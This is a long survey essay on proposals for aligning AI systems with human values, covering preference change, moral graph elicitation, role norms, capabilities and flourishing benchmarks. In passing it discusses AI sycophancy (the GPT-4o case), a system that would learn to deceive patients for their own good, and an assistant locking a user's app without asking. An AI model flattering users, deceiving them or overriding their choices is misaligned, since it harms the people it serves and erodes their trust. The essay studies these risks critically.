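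If no single self can settle the matter, designers might instead regulate how a system changes people, as *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) proposes. The paper starts from evidence that people have several layers of preference, from passing urges to lasting values, and that these change over time and are shaped partly by interaction, including how a question is asked. A system that talks to someone every day will therefore influence what she wants, whether or not anyone intends it to.

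In their model, the system still tries to improve the person's estimated well-being, but it must obey five constraints on how it affects her. They call these constraints meta-preferences.

| Constraint | What it requires | What designers still have to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Conflict between a person's urges, goals, identity and values stays below a limit | How to separate the layers, and how much conflict to allow |
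| Reflective endorsement | Looking back at the end, she does not reject what happened | When the end is, and how much regret to allow |
| Bounded influence | Her preferences do not move too far or too fast from a baseline | The baseline and the limits |
| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors behind her preferences do not get worse | What evidence settles the facts |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less certain the system is about her preferences, the more it keeps her options open | Which options matter |

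Bob's case is a good test of these constraints. Reflective endorsement does not protect him, because it relies on the judgment of his final self, who is pleased with the change. Inner coherence may not protect him either, since a convinced believer's urges and values can agree perfectly. If the conspiracy theories are false and his new tastes depend on believing them, epistemic integrity rules out the conversion, however grateful he is. It still allows the piano lessons, because they give the boy no false beliefs. Distinguishing the two cases is an advance on Carroll and colleagues' model, which gave them the same numbers.

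But a system can change people without misleading them. Kanwal and Tran give the example of a feed that favours short, stimulating videos and gradually wears down a person's appetite for anything longer. She need not believe anything false, and she may not miss the books she used to read. Bounded influence is the constraint meant for such cases. It compares the preferences she would be expected to have under the system, at each time *t*, with those she would have under a baseline policy π₀:

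$$\Delta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)$$

Here *d* is a measure of distance. The designer sets one limit on Δ at each step and another on its sum over time.

Measuring the distance between preferences doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. Someone who becomes kinder may have moved as far as someone who becomes crueller, so a limit strict enough to prevent the second change would also prevent the first. The formula can also miss large changes because it compares averages. If a system had an even chance of turning a moderate into a zealot for either of two opposite causes, her expected preferences could stay the same, and the system would score zero.

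Much also depends on the baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest using little or no intervention in some settings and a human tutor's influence in education. They acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention works badly when a person is already on a path involving addiction, discrimination or violence, because preserving her agency might then require the system to intervene. A designer who chooses the tutor for one person and no intervention for another must already have a view about which changes would be good for them.

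The constraints can also conflict. The woman with the videos might ask her assistant to lock the app at midnight. The lock would serve inner coherence, since Kanwal and Tran want systems to help people's immediate choices fit their deeper commitments. But it seems to go against empowerment, which requires a system to keep her options open when her wishes conflict, as they do here. Which constraint should take priority depends on how much her freedom to use the app at one in the morning matters compared with her sleep.

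The proposal depends on a theory of value even before the constraints apply. Kanwal and Tran define the well-being that the system should promote as including both objective aspects of flourishing and the satisfaction of preferences, but they do not specify those aspects or how to weigh them against what a person wants. They accept that once preferences can change, alignment is underdetermined without a further view of which changes are improvements. The proposal needs a theory of value to determine which changes are legitimate, and it is partly meant to make designers state the one they are using.

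Even so, a designer may not need a complete theory. Courts can set aside a contract signed under threat or because of a lie without deciding what makes a life go well. A company could likewise test whether its assistant leaves users with more false beliefs, or changes their views much faster than a human adviser would. Both tests rely on value judgements about truth and how quickly one party may change another's mind, but people who disagree about the good life could accept the tests.

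Nobody has yet tried the proposal on real users. Kanwal and Tran call it a sketch and leave open how to measure each quantity. A system would have to infer a person's changing preferences from what she does, writes and rates. It would also have to separate her wants from her mistakes, which is already difficult when wants stay fixed. The GPT-4o case suggests a more modest use for the idea, which is to test for sycophancy before launch. OpenAI had no such test when its testers became uneasy, and it could have had one without deciding which of a user's changing preferences to serve.

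## Representing values as the reasons behind choices

A thumbs-up shows that a user liked an answer, but not what she liked about it. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a public dataset of ratings. A user typed a nonsense sentence, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" In one reply, the chatbot apologised for not speaking the language and asked the user to rephrase in English. In a longer reply, it asked what "flurk" and "glooben" meant. The rater preferred the longer one.

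The rater's written reason was that the shorter reply seemed a little snarky and its request for English dismissive. An observer who knew only the choice might conclude instead that the rater likes detail. The two explanations lead to different predictions. Given a brief, friendly reply and a long, condescending one, someone who likes detail may pick the long reply, while someone who dislikes condescension will pick the brief one.

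An ordering of options leaves out the reasons behind it. Edelman and colleagues point out that when someone puts her career before her relationships, the ordering is the same whether she is ambitious or giving in to social pressure. The missing reasons also matter when people disagree. One group may rank free speech above content moderation because open argument helps people find the truth, while another does the reverse to protect people's dignity and safety. If we have only the two rankings, this looks like a difference in taste, and we can't tell which facts or arguments might change anyone's mind.

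Some reasons don't show up in a person's choices. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, study people who care about the overall pattern of a rule's decisions. Suppose a man thinks a hospital network should give half of its donated kidneys to each of two regions. If he is asked to choose between two equally sick patients, one from each region, he has no reason to favour either, because the answer depends on where the other kidneys go. His answers will look like those of someone who doesn't care about regions. Flanigan and Si show that comparisons of single cases cannot reveal the most extreme priorities of this kind, and suggest asking people about their priorities directly.

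### Thick concepts and strong evaluation

Philosophers distinguish thin evaluative concepts, such as "better", from thick ones, such as "honest" or "kind", which describe something as well as evaluate it. If a friend tells you that one plumber is better than another, you learn only how she ranks them, but if she tells you that he is more honest, you also learn that he is more likely to tell you about a cheap way to fix your boiler.

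"Preference" is a thin concept, and a utility function built from preferences is just as thin. *Accounting for Context (2026)* similarly criticizes research on moral uncertainty for often representing an ethical theory as a utility function or a preference ordering, which leaves out how and why the theory supports its verdicts.

In a related distinction, the philosopher Charles Taylor distinguished weak from strong evaluation in 1977. In weak evaluation, something is good just because a person wants it, as when she picks one flavour of ice cream over another. In strong evaluation, she judges her wants themselves as, for example, noble or base, courageous or cowardly. The woman who stays up late might describe another episode as a well-earned rest or as hiding from tomorrow. Both descriptions could fit the same evening, but they suggest different alternatives. A hot bath would work as well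 as the episode if she needs a rest, but it wouldn't help her face tomorrow if she is hiding from it.

### One decision in three stages

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose an "evaluate, commensurate, decide" model of how people get from such concepts to a choice. In their example, someone might leave a democracy, where she risks poverty, for a secure but unfree country. She could, for instance, be a nurse whose daughter needs expensive medicine.

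She first evaluates both options by each concept that matters to her. To judge security, she works out whether she would earn enough to cover the rent and the medicine, and finds that moving is better. To judge freedom, she considers whether she could vote, join a union or criticise the government, and finds that staying is better.

She then commensurates, meaning she works out how these separate judgements bear on each other in her situation. She might decide that she must be able to afford the medicine, and that among the options that allow this, she wants as much freedom as possible. Only moving would let her afford the medicine, so she prefers to move. If she had no daughter, she might find no way to weigh freedom against security, and the model would then leave her preference undefined.

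Finally, she decides by turning her preference into a plan, such as applying for a visa in the spring. If she has no preference, she still has to do something, and she might take a one-year contract abroad that lets her come back.

Suppose her own government then starts to pay for the medicine. We can't infer what she wants now from her earlier preference for moving, but we can from her reason for it. Both countries now meet her requirement, and she would have more freedom at home.

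A utility function with a heavy penalty for going without the medicine would give the same prediction, so the benefit here comes more from knowing her reason than from the three stages. Unlike the utility function, the model keeps her separate judgements, records why she traded them off as she did, and allows for a blank. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also want to avoid treating a value as a simple feature of an option, like its price. To judge whether an action was helpful, for example, we have to work out what the other person was trying to do and whether the action got them closer to it.

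But this model requires an observer to separate three procedures, when Armstrong and Mindermann could not separate even a reward function from a planner. The nurse's move is as consistent with caring nothing for freedom as with caring about it but putting her daughter first. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that decisions alone may reveal too little, and suggest drawing on language models, which seem to have learned from human writing a good deal about what words like "honest" mean. That would help an observer understand what honesty is in general, but finding out how much freedom matters to this nurse probably requires asking her.

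### From an interview to a graph

Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman, in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, describe moral graph elicitation, a way of asking people about their values. Drawing on Taylor, they define values as criteria people use in choosing that are not merely instrumental. If you are choosing a restaurant where you can reconnect with an old friend, you will check that it is open and look for somewhere intimate enough to talk. Only the second criterion counts as a value, because it concerns something you care about for its own sake.

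Each participant picks a difficult question that a user might ask ChatGPT and says what ChatGPT should consider in responding. One question comes from a parent whose ten-year-old son refuses to do his homework and spends all his time at his computer. A chatbot based on GPT-4 then interviews the participant. It usually asks what she pays attention to when she makes similar choices herself. If she answers with a rule or a slogan, it can ask what good thing the rule is meant to protect, or ask for a story about her own life or about someone she admires.

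The chatbot records the result on a "values card", which has a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to. One card, Igniting Curiosity, lists moments when the user's eyes light up with interest and opportunities to guide the user towards their passions. Another, Inspiring Discipline, lists role models and the sense of achievement that comes from disciplined action. The researchers chose this format because single words are too vague. "Honesty", for example, might mean qualifying claims to fit the evidence, taking care that others don't misunderstand you, or speaking in a way that feels true to yourself.

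Participants then judge whether one value is wiser than another in a particular context. Here, a value is wiser if a person who learns to choose by it no longer needs the other one in that context, because it makes clear what mattered about the other or balances it with further concerns. GPT-4 writes a short story about someone who moves from one value to another, and participants say whether that person became wiser. In one story, the character realises that she valued discipline for the achievement and personal growth it brings, and that curiosity can be a stronger source of both.

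If most participants agree, the program draws an arrow from discipline to curiosity for contexts that involve motivation. These arrows make up the moral graph. There is no arrow between curiosity and a healthy family environment, because participants thought each was important in its own way.

To find the leading value in each context, the researchers used PageRank, an algorithm that Google's founders devised to rank web pages. A page ranks higher if highly ranked pages link to it, and a value ranks higher if people judge it wiser than other highly ranked values. If participants judge A wiser than B, and D wiser than A, then D gains from both judgements, even if nobody compared D with B. This assumes that D is also wiser than B, and the researchers say that this kind of inference needs more study.

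### A trial with 500 Americans

Klingefjord and colleagues tried the method on 500 people who matched the US population in age, sex and political affiliation. Participants could choose the question about homework, one from a Christian girl considering an abortion, or one about the weapons that rioters used on 6 January 2021.

The process took a median of 15 minutes and produced a graph of 85 values and 100 arrows. About 97% of participants ended up with a card, and 89% felt well represented by the process. Participants also saw their own value beside one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and 89% agreed that their value was in a fair position. Two comparison studies of 300 people each used Pol.is, a website where people submit statements and vote on each other's. Participants rated the interviews more highly on every relevant question.

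The researchers call the graph coherent because it contained only one small cycle. But the graph had little more than one arrow per value, so few cycles could have formed.

They also looked for signs that the method can identify expertise without anyone choosing experts in advance. A language model found 60 interviews in which participants said they had had or considered an abortion. Informed Autonomy, the value that came up most often in these interviews, rose to the top of the PageRank ranking as the researchers added more people's judgements, while its rank by direct votes fell slightly. The result is encouraging, but it concerns one value on one question, and only 22% of the 60 interviews produced that value.

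In another test, participants saw cards from all three questions and selected those that would be wise to apply to their own question. They selected 38.2% of the cards from their own question and 38.3% of the cards from the others. Klingefjord and colleagues take this to mean that the values carry over to new situations. However, the program had already picked cards that resembled the participant's own value, which made participants more likely to select cards from other questions. The similar rates could also mean that the cards were so general that they suit almost any question, which is the kind of vagueness the researchers wanted to avoid.

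The participants judged the interviews and the graph. The researchers left training a chatbot on the graph for later work, so the trial cannot show whether such a chatbot would give the parent or the girl better advice.

### The case for thick models of value

Edelman, Lowe and Klingefjord later joined a larger group of researchers to argue for what they call thick models of value. These representations restrict what can count as a value or norm, and record how values relate to each other and what justifies them. A moral graph is one example.

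One argument against preference orderings is that they leave out people's reasons. Edelman and colleagues add that preferences cannot capture what an action means to other people. For example, audiences applaud to show appreciation. Someone who explains applause by preferences alone has to suppose that each person finds clapping rewarding in itself or benefits from it in some other way, and neither explanation accounts for the appreciation that applause expresses.

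Many developers now describe values in ordinary language, for example by instructing a model to be helpful, honest and harmless. Edelman and colleagues think this is too imprecise. Suppose a student asks a chatbot for the answers to a take-home exam. A model told to be helpful could give the answers so the student passes, refuse so the student learns, or explain the ideas without giving the answers. The word "helpful" does not determine which is right. Developers can add further instructions, but they can't easily predict how these will interact. People can also write down anything as a value, including slogans such as "Family Values", which may express a considered view about children's welfare or just show which side someone is on.

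Klingefjord and colleagues concede that a capable language model told to be "wise" could draw on its own understanding of what wisdom requires in each context, but they object that nobody could then check which values it was using. Their own method reduces this problem because a critic can see which values card the model used and trace it back to the people who supplied it. It doesn't remove the problem, since a card is also a few lines of text, and in their demonstration a language model chose which card to apply and how.

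Edelman and colleagues group the ways of restricting what counts as a value or norm under four headings.

| What a value or norm must do | Something that qualifies | Something that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Have the right subject or form, such as being part of living well | Intimacy with a friend | Acquiring wealth, which is a means to other things |
| Be connected to what people practise or accept | A rule that a community follows in order to cooperate | A passing trend |
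| Hold up from many points of view | Honesty, which is useful to many people in many situations | A preference that suits one person in one situation |
| Improve on another value or norm | Respect for the person you are talking to, if it shows when to put honesty before tact | A change that results from manipulation |

They compare these restrictions to a grammar, which limits how people can form sentences but not what they can say. The aim is to avoid imposing any single idea of the good life. But the requirements can conflict. Suppose a village has long shunned anyone who marries an outsider. The villagers accept and enforce this norm, so it meets the second requirement. It probably fails the third if the villagers must be able to justify it to the couple they shun. Deciding which requirement takes priority is therefore a moral judgement as well as a choice of format.

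### Learning principles from written reasons

Bell and colleagues tested a simpler way to use reasons. Some developers train models on a "constitution", a list of written principles, and an existing method uses a language model to guess such principles from raters' choices. Bell and colleagues also gave the language model the reasons that raters had written. It rephrased them as general principles, and the researchers grouped similar principles and had it summarise each group. They then scored each principle by how well it predicted the raters' choices:

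$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{correct predictions}}{\text{comparisons where the principle is relevant} + 9}$$

Adding 9 to the denominator penalises principles that rarely apply. A principle that was right in all three of its relevant comparisons would score only 0.25, while one that was right in 70 out of 91 would score 0.7.

Even honest reasons for choices can be incomplete, because raters seldom mention dangers that current models already avoid. Words related to fairness appeared in 0.7% of the raters' explanations, compared with 11.5% of answers to a different survey that asked people in general terms what principles AI should follow. Bell and colleagues therefore took five principles from the raters' reasons and five from the survey.

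Fifty-one people compared this list with ten principles that the existing method had derived from choices alone. For their own use, 41 preferred the new list and 10 preferred the old one. When asked which was better grounded morally, 43 favoured the new list, 2 favoured the old one and 6 rated them equally.

The experiment can't separate the effect of using reasons from the effect of the survey, so this result is weaker support for using reasons than it looks. The old list mostly covers style and thoroughness, with principles such as using clear paragraphs. All 70 explanations that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness favoured the new list, and these themes were much more common in the survey than in the raters' reasons.

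When another 50 people rated principles one at a time, the new list's advantage disappeared. Its principles scored about the same as the old ones on most measures and lower on fairness, averaging 4.08 out of 5 against 4.33. Bell and colleagues conclude that people judge a constitution as a whole. That seems plausible, since a list of ten sensible principles about style could have each one rated highly and still omit safety.

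The researchers also trained a small language model on each list and gave both models 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. They coded the answers themselves and found harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of those from the model trained on the new list, compared with 37% of those from the model trained on the old list. Again, the survey may explain the difference, because nothing on the old list concerns harm. A better test of the reasons would derive both lists from the same choices and show the language model the raters' reasons for only one of them.

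### Whether people know their reasons

Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. The methods that researchers have tried rely on the reasons people give, and people can be wrong about their reasons. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported an experiment in which shoppers judged four identical pairs of stockings. They tended to choose the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position as a reason. The woman with the videos might likewise tell an interviewer that she values good storytelling, when she would have watched almost anything at that hour.

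Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that stated reasons can justify people's actions even if they don't cause them. If an assistant should act on considerations the woman would stand by, whether she thinks good storytelling is worth staying up for matters more than whether it explains what she did last night. This answer is reasonable if the aim is to find out what she endorses, but it doesn't help predict what she will do. It also assumes she would still stand by the reason later, which is doubtful if she made it up to satisfy the interviewer.

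Klingefjord and colleagues try to guard against invented reasons by asking people about their own past choices. They argue that someone is unlikely to know in detail what to attend to unless she has often chosen that way. Researchers could test this by asking participants a few months later which of their recent decisions they endorse, then checking whether their cards predict the answers, and whether they do so better than a record of their earlier choices.

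### The interviewer and the format

The interviewer may also influence the answers. Klingefjord and colleagues print the full interview with the participant whose first answer their program rated most ideological. She said of the girl considering an abortion, "Do what Jesus would want you to do. Don't do it." When the chatbot asked about her own life, she recalled thinking in college that she was pregnant, and said she would have had an abortion then. She had since changed her mind. Looking back, she thought about how scared she had been and how others would feel, and said the Bible now guided her.

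The chatbot then showed her a card called Religious Adherence, under which ChatGPT should help users follow their religious beliefs. The card included feelings of loyalty and blessing that she had not mentioned, and left out her fear and her concern for others. She approved of it for Christians, but objected that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own. The chatbot assured her that the card was about ChatGPT's interactions with her, although the study's purpose was to combine many people's values into one target for training. She accepted the card, "but only with fellow Christians", and the chatbot did not revise it before the interview ended.

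One interview can't show how often this happens, and the researchers did not pick it as a typical case. But Edelman and colleagues object to values written as plain text partly because users in long conversations may accept what a model suggests, and the same objection applies here. GPT-4 also wrote the stories behind the judgements of wisdom, with instructions to make each change seem like a plausible gain. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people, and suggest using real stories from participants' conversations instead. Researchers could also write equally persuasive stories in both directions, from discipline to curiosity and from curiosity to discipline, and see whether participants still favour one direction.

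The format of the cards may favour one view of value. The participant believed that abortion is murder and that God forbids it. The cards list things to attend to, which suits someone who thinks the girl has a decision to weigh, but not someone who thinks God has already settled the matter. In the finished graph, the leading value in the same branch as the participant's was Faith-Anchored Personal Growth, which would have ChatGPT consider the girl's personal relationship with her faith and the importance of her conscience. The process may therefore produce agreement partly by turning a prohibition into something milder.

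Defenders of the method have several replies. Participants whose first answers were more ideological were, on average, just as likely as others to say that their values expressed what they cared about, so most did not seem to feel misrepresented. Edelman and colleagues' broader approach also covers norms, so a designer could record a prohibition as a norm without first turning it into a list of things to attend to. Klingefjord and colleagues expect some conflicts to remain, and where people cannot agree on a wiser value, the researchers would leave the matter to the model's discretion, train separate models or hold a vote.

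These replies rest on a trial of only Americans, and the researchers say they do not yet know how the method would work in countries such as Nigeria or China. Until then, a designer could at least keep objections like this participant's on the card, so that anyone inspecting the graph would see who had accepted a value and on what condition.

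## Role norms, capabilities and flourishing as targets for AI systems

Even a full account of a person's values doesn't determine what an AI system should do for her, because that also depends on the system's job. A shop assistant and a close friend may both know that a woman wants to drink less, but only the friend should bring it up when she buys wine.

### Standards that go with a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning each AI system with standards for its role that the people it affects would negotiate. For example, a self-driving car would follow the rules of the road. They would still let a system maximise a single reward function in narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people can usually say how much quality they would give up for a lower price.

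They argue that RLHF already works this way, whatever developers call it. Developers typically ask raters which answer is more helpful or less harmful, not which one they would like to have, just as a dog show judge can put a poodle first without wanting a poodle. On this reading, the ratings are evidence about a standard, which is the actual target. This explains why developers pay raters to judge answers to other people's questions, but it doesn't show that the standard is a good one, since the company usually writes the raters' instructions.

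A general-purpose assistant has a much broader role, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues start from the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant admits that it may not know what a person wants. It helps her understand a hard choice, then lets her make it. It recognises that her values can take priority over her immediate request, but it doesn't manipulate those values or stop them from changing. It also refuses to harm other people on her behalf.

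Suppose the woman who stays up late asks this assistant for another episode at one in the morning. It would treat her nine nights of watching and her morning remarks as evidence of what she wants, rather than as orders. It might tell her that the episode ends at two, remind her what she said at breakfast, and play it if she still wants it. People don't generally expect a video app, whose role is more like a cinema's, to send them to bed, but they might reasonably object if it started the next episode before they had a chance to stop it.

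### How people would agree on the standards

When a system affects many people, designers could instead add up everyone's preferences. John Harsanyi published a theorem in 1955 that seems to support this. Suppose the AI system and every person satisfy the axioms of expected utility and share the same beliefs, and the system prefers one outcome to another whenever everyone does. Its utility function must then be a weighted sum of theirs:

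$$U(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,U_i(x)$$

Here $U_i$ is person *i*'s utility function and $w_i$ is its weight. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, and Harsanyi needed a separate argument for making them equal. The theorem also assumes complete preferences, and equal weights mean little unless we can compare one person's utility with another's. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that finding the best outcome for all of humanity would take an impossible amount of computation, and that no company likely to build an AI system for this purpose has an incentive to make it impartial.

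Adding up preferences can also measure the wrong thing. Suppose a developer asks users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that can generate copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. Their answers are a fair measure of what they would enjoy, but not of how the chatbot would affect the stories' authors. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might have a veto, either out of respect for their claims or because everyone would accept such a rule once they understood its benefits and drawbacks.

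Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call their own approach contractualist, after theories that base moral or political rules on agreement. The people affected would negotiate general requirements and leave the details of training to developers. Their paper describes two accounts of what makes an agreement fair. Under the first, everyone must end up better off than they were in a fair starting position. Under the second, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour, developers must be able to justify the requirements to each person on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject.

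A video company, its users and their families might negotiate whether to turn off autoplay after midnight. If the starting position is today's app, the company loses revenue and can refuse. If the starting position is a world without the app, everyone may gain from the app with or without the rule. The first account therefore doesn't settle the question until someone decides which starting position is fair. On the second account, the users' lost sleep seems a better reason for the rule than the company's lost revenue is against it, but the negotiators have to supply that judgement themselves.

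People may also fail to agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that developers could use standards that people would accept if they negotiated. This is easier than a real negotiation, but the developer has to imagine what the other parties would say. If a system hardly affects anyone else, each party could run its own. Disagreement is most dangerous when a system can seriously harm outsiders, and in that case Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can only hope that the parties will agree on minimal safety standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are probably right that people will agree on a few rules more easily than on a way of weighing everyone's preferences.

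Wang objects that the norms for a role can also be incommensurable when they conflict. An assistant should do what the woman asks and should also respect her considered aims, but there is no fixed rate for trading one against the other. Even if every expert agreed on the right values and was certain about them, several ways of weighing them could be equally permissible.

This is a good objection to the hope that norms will always single out one action. It is less of a problem for the ideal of a good assistant, who is supposed to recognise hard choices and return them to the user. But a self-driving car can't consult its passengers about how to divide risk between a cyclist and a pedestrian. Wang suggests giving a system several reward models with slightly different weights, so that disagreement between them signals a hard choice, as the range of weights did for the student choosing between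 law and music. Wang has not tested the idea, and it would detect such conflicts without resolving them.

### What people are able to do and be

Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum judge how people fare by their capabilities, meaning the things they are able to do and be. They use "functionings" for what a person actually does and is, such as reading or being well nourished. In Sen's example, someone who fasts and someone who starves may eat equally little, but only the person fasting could have eaten more. Resources are also an incomplete measure, since a public library is little use to somebody who can't read or can't get there.

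London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, turn this into a formal account of what it means for an AI system to assist someone. A person has resources *x*, characteristics *c* such as eyesight or literacy, and social conditions *s* such as good roads. If *f* is the way she uses her resources, her functionings are

$$b = f(x;\, s,\, c)$$

A person's freedom *Q* is the set of all the functionings she could reach by choosing different resources and uses. Its subset *Q\** contains the functionings that give her an acceptable minimum of each basic capability. London and Heidari point to Nussbaum's list of ten such capabilities, which includes bodily health, practical reason, affiliation and play.

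The model separates a person's passing preferences, *u*, from her considered values, *v*. Because *v* has one number for each of her life goals, the model allows for preferential gaps. A system that satisfies only a passing preference provides a weak benefit, as when a smart speaker saves her from picking up her phone to play music. To assist her in the model's sense, a system must improve her basic capabilities or her ability to pursue her considered goals.

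London and Heidari also set two conditions that any acceptable interaction must meet. It must not leave *Q\** empty, so she must still be able to live above the minimum. It must also preserve her best options. An option is among her best if no alternative is at least as good for every goal and better for one. For each of these, she must still have something at least as good for every goal:

$$\text{for every } b \text{ among the best in } Q, \text{ there is some } b' \text{ in } Q' \text{ with } v(b') \geq v(b)$$

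Here *Q′* is her freedom after the interaction.

Suppose an assistant locks the woman's video app at midnight without asking her. In invented numbers, sleep scores 8 for health and 3 for enjoyment, while watching scores 4 for health and 7 for enjoyment. Neither option is better on both counts, so the lock removes one of her best options and fails the second condition. But if late-night enjoyment is not among her considered goals, only health matters, and the lock passes. The result depends on *v*, which the formal account takes as given, so anyone applying the account to her would still have to work out which of her wants express her values.

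The second condition can also be too strict. Like Pareto optimisation, it protects an option that is slightly better for one goal and far worse for all the others. London and Heidari want to give engineers and ethicists a shared vocabulary, and don't intend a computer to check these conditions automatically. The model works well as a shared vocabulary because its users have to state whether a feature serves a passing wish, a considered goal or a basic need.

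London and Heidari use the same vocabulary to say when someone may override another person's choice. Two friends are talking on a subway platform when one absent-mindedly steps onto the wrong train, and her friend drags her off. They think this is justified because he knows what she would choose if she were paying attention, she is unaware of a fact that would change her choice, he has no time to tell her, and the indignity is small compared with a trip in the wrong direction.

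An unrequested lock on the woman's app fails this test because she knows she will be tired and the assistant has time to remind her. Most interventions by a chatbot would fail for the second reason, since a chatbot can usually tell the user what it knows. But the test was designed for cases of ignorance, and the woman's problem may be a lack of self-control. It is unclear how the test applies to a lock that she requested at breakfast and wants to remove at one in the morning.

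### Flourishing as a goal

London and Heidari leave people to decide what to do with their capabilities. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want AI systems to actively support human flourishing while remaining safe. The group includes researchers from several universities and from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They argue that alignment research has concentrated on preventing harm, just as twentieth-century psychology concentrated on mental illness until some psychologists began to study what makes lives go well. They also argue that a system can satisfy every safety rule without doing anyone much good.

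Laukkonen and colleagues picture a system's possible behaviour as a landscape. Safety rules push the system away from unsafe regions but let it wander across a wide area that is merely safe. A positive goal would draw it towards behaviour that helps people. They hope this would also prevent problems such as sycophancy, so that developers need not fix them one at a time. They support this mainly by analogy with research in which positive psychology reduced psychiatric symptoms. The analogy is weak for sycophancy, because flattery makes people happy, at least for a while, and happiness is one part of flourishing. A system with a crude measure of flourishing might therefore flatter its users more.

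Measuring flourishing is therefore important. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) describes an early attempt, made for the technology company Gloo. The benchmark has 1,229 questions about character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. About 69% have a correct answer, and many of these come from existing tests of subjects such as anatomy or philosophy. In the rest, a model responds to a realistic situation. A second language model, playing an expert in the relevant area, grades the response against a list of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the advice is practical.

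Judges for the other areas can grade the same response if they think it is relevant to their area. Advice on retirement savings, for example, can earn points for relationships by suggesting a talk with the family. Each area's score is the geometric mean of three numbers: the share of correct answers, the grade for responses in that area, and the grade for relevant responses in other areas. The overall score is the geometric mean of the seven area scores. A geometric mean multiplies the scores and takes a root, so one low score lowers the result more than it would in an ordinary average.

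OpenAI's o3 came first of 28 models, with 72 out of 100. Hilliard and colleagues set 90 as the threshold for strong alignment, which they admit is somewhat arbitrary, and no model reached it. The models are now old, but their scores still show how the benchmark works. The models averaged 81 for finances and 35 for faith, where o3 scored 43. A model that scored 43 for faith and 100 in the other six areas would get only 89 overall. Without faith, o3's overall score would have been 78.

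The overall result depends heavily on the decision to include faith. Most of the benchmark follows the work of Tyler VanderWeele, who directs Harvard's Human Flourishing Program, but he regards a religious community as one route to flourishing rather than a principal component of it. Hilliard and colleagues added faith because it is central to many people's lives, and because research by the Barna Group, which studies faith and culture, found that people active in a church tend to flourish more.

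Differences between models' character scores mostly reflect how well the models answer multiple-choice moral questions. In the published results, scores on those questions ran from 6 to 80, while scores for advice all fell between 81 and 91. GPT-4o mini answered 6% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, fewer than it would have by guessing, but scored 85 for its advice. Neither measure shows whether anyone who took the advice became kinder, healthier or happier.

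Gloo has since shown how much models' scores depend on the standard used. In *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing*, Skytland, Parsons and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on a revised set of 807 questions. They scored the models once by a general standard and once by a Christian one, using different judges and criteria but the same questions and scoring method. Scores by the Christian standard were about 17 points lower across the areas of flourishing and 31 points lower for faith.

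Skytland and colleagues conclude that the models are not neutral. They describe a "Procedural Secularism" that avoids theological commitments, puts individual autonomy first and relies on the language of therapy or consensus. The models plausibly lean this way, but the 17-point gap does not measure how far. Almost any more specific standard would lower the scores, probably including a Buddhist one. Skytland and colleagues also attribute the gap to what developers train for, although they did not compare models trained in different ways.

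### A floor that nobody can negotiate away

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, agree that satisfying preferences is the wrong target, but they don't consider negotiated agreement a reliable replacement. People with bad values may agree on a standard that endorses those values. For example, where people see bribery as normal, an assistant that followed local norms would help arrange bribes.

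Kazeev and Phan want every system to meet a fixed minimum regardless of what people prefer. Each system should aim for competence, meaning that it solves the user's actual problem, and must be factually accurate, honest and lawful in doing so. Beyond this minimum, systems could differ in language, manners and how they make the many trade-offs on which reasonable people disagree. Kazeev and Phan would test each part of the minimum against something other than approval. A developer could judge business advice by whether the business survives, and honesty by whether a model's stated confidence matches the probabilities it has calculated.

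Judging a system by results creates a danger that Kazeev and Phan call the paternalism loophole. Patients are more likely to keep taking a medicine if they overestimate how well it works, so a system that pursued only good outcomes would learn to exaggerate, deceiving patients for their own good rather than to win their approval. Kazeev and Phan therefore require the system to be honest whatever the outcome. The woman's assistant could mention the time tactfully, but it could not falsely tell her that the series gets worse after the fourth episode.

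The floor rules out that lie but does not determine whether the assistant should play the episode. Kazeev and Phan measure competence by the user's own goal, and the woman has two conflicting goals. They treat choices between such goals as legitimate trade-offs, so someone still has to decide how to make them.

The minimum standard is also not entirely fixed. Kazeev and Phan accept that an assistant with absolute standards of honesty would lose its users, so they ask only that it be more honest than the society around it. The assistant could write a persuasive sales pitch but not a fake testimonial. They would also let it omit information when the law requires this, as the European "right to be forgotten" sometimes does, provided the developer discloses the omission as far as the law allows.

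Kazeev and Phan justify the floor by saying that people aspire to it when they reflect on the AI they would want. This appeals to idealised preferences, so they need a way to find out what people would want on reflection. Someone who prefers comforting answers could reply that she has reflected and still prefers them. Their best answer is that many people rely on the same systems, and errors that comfort one person can mislead others.

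### What developers say and what their systems do

According to the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, Claude should give weight to users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests. Users may rely on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection, so Claude need not teach programming to someone who asks for a piece of code. The constitution also warns against paternalism and moralising.

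OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, puts more emphasis on helping users and developers achieve their own goals. It also rules out sycophancy. In October 2025 OpenAI added a section on respecting users' ties to other people, meant to discourage isolation and emotional reliance on the assistant.

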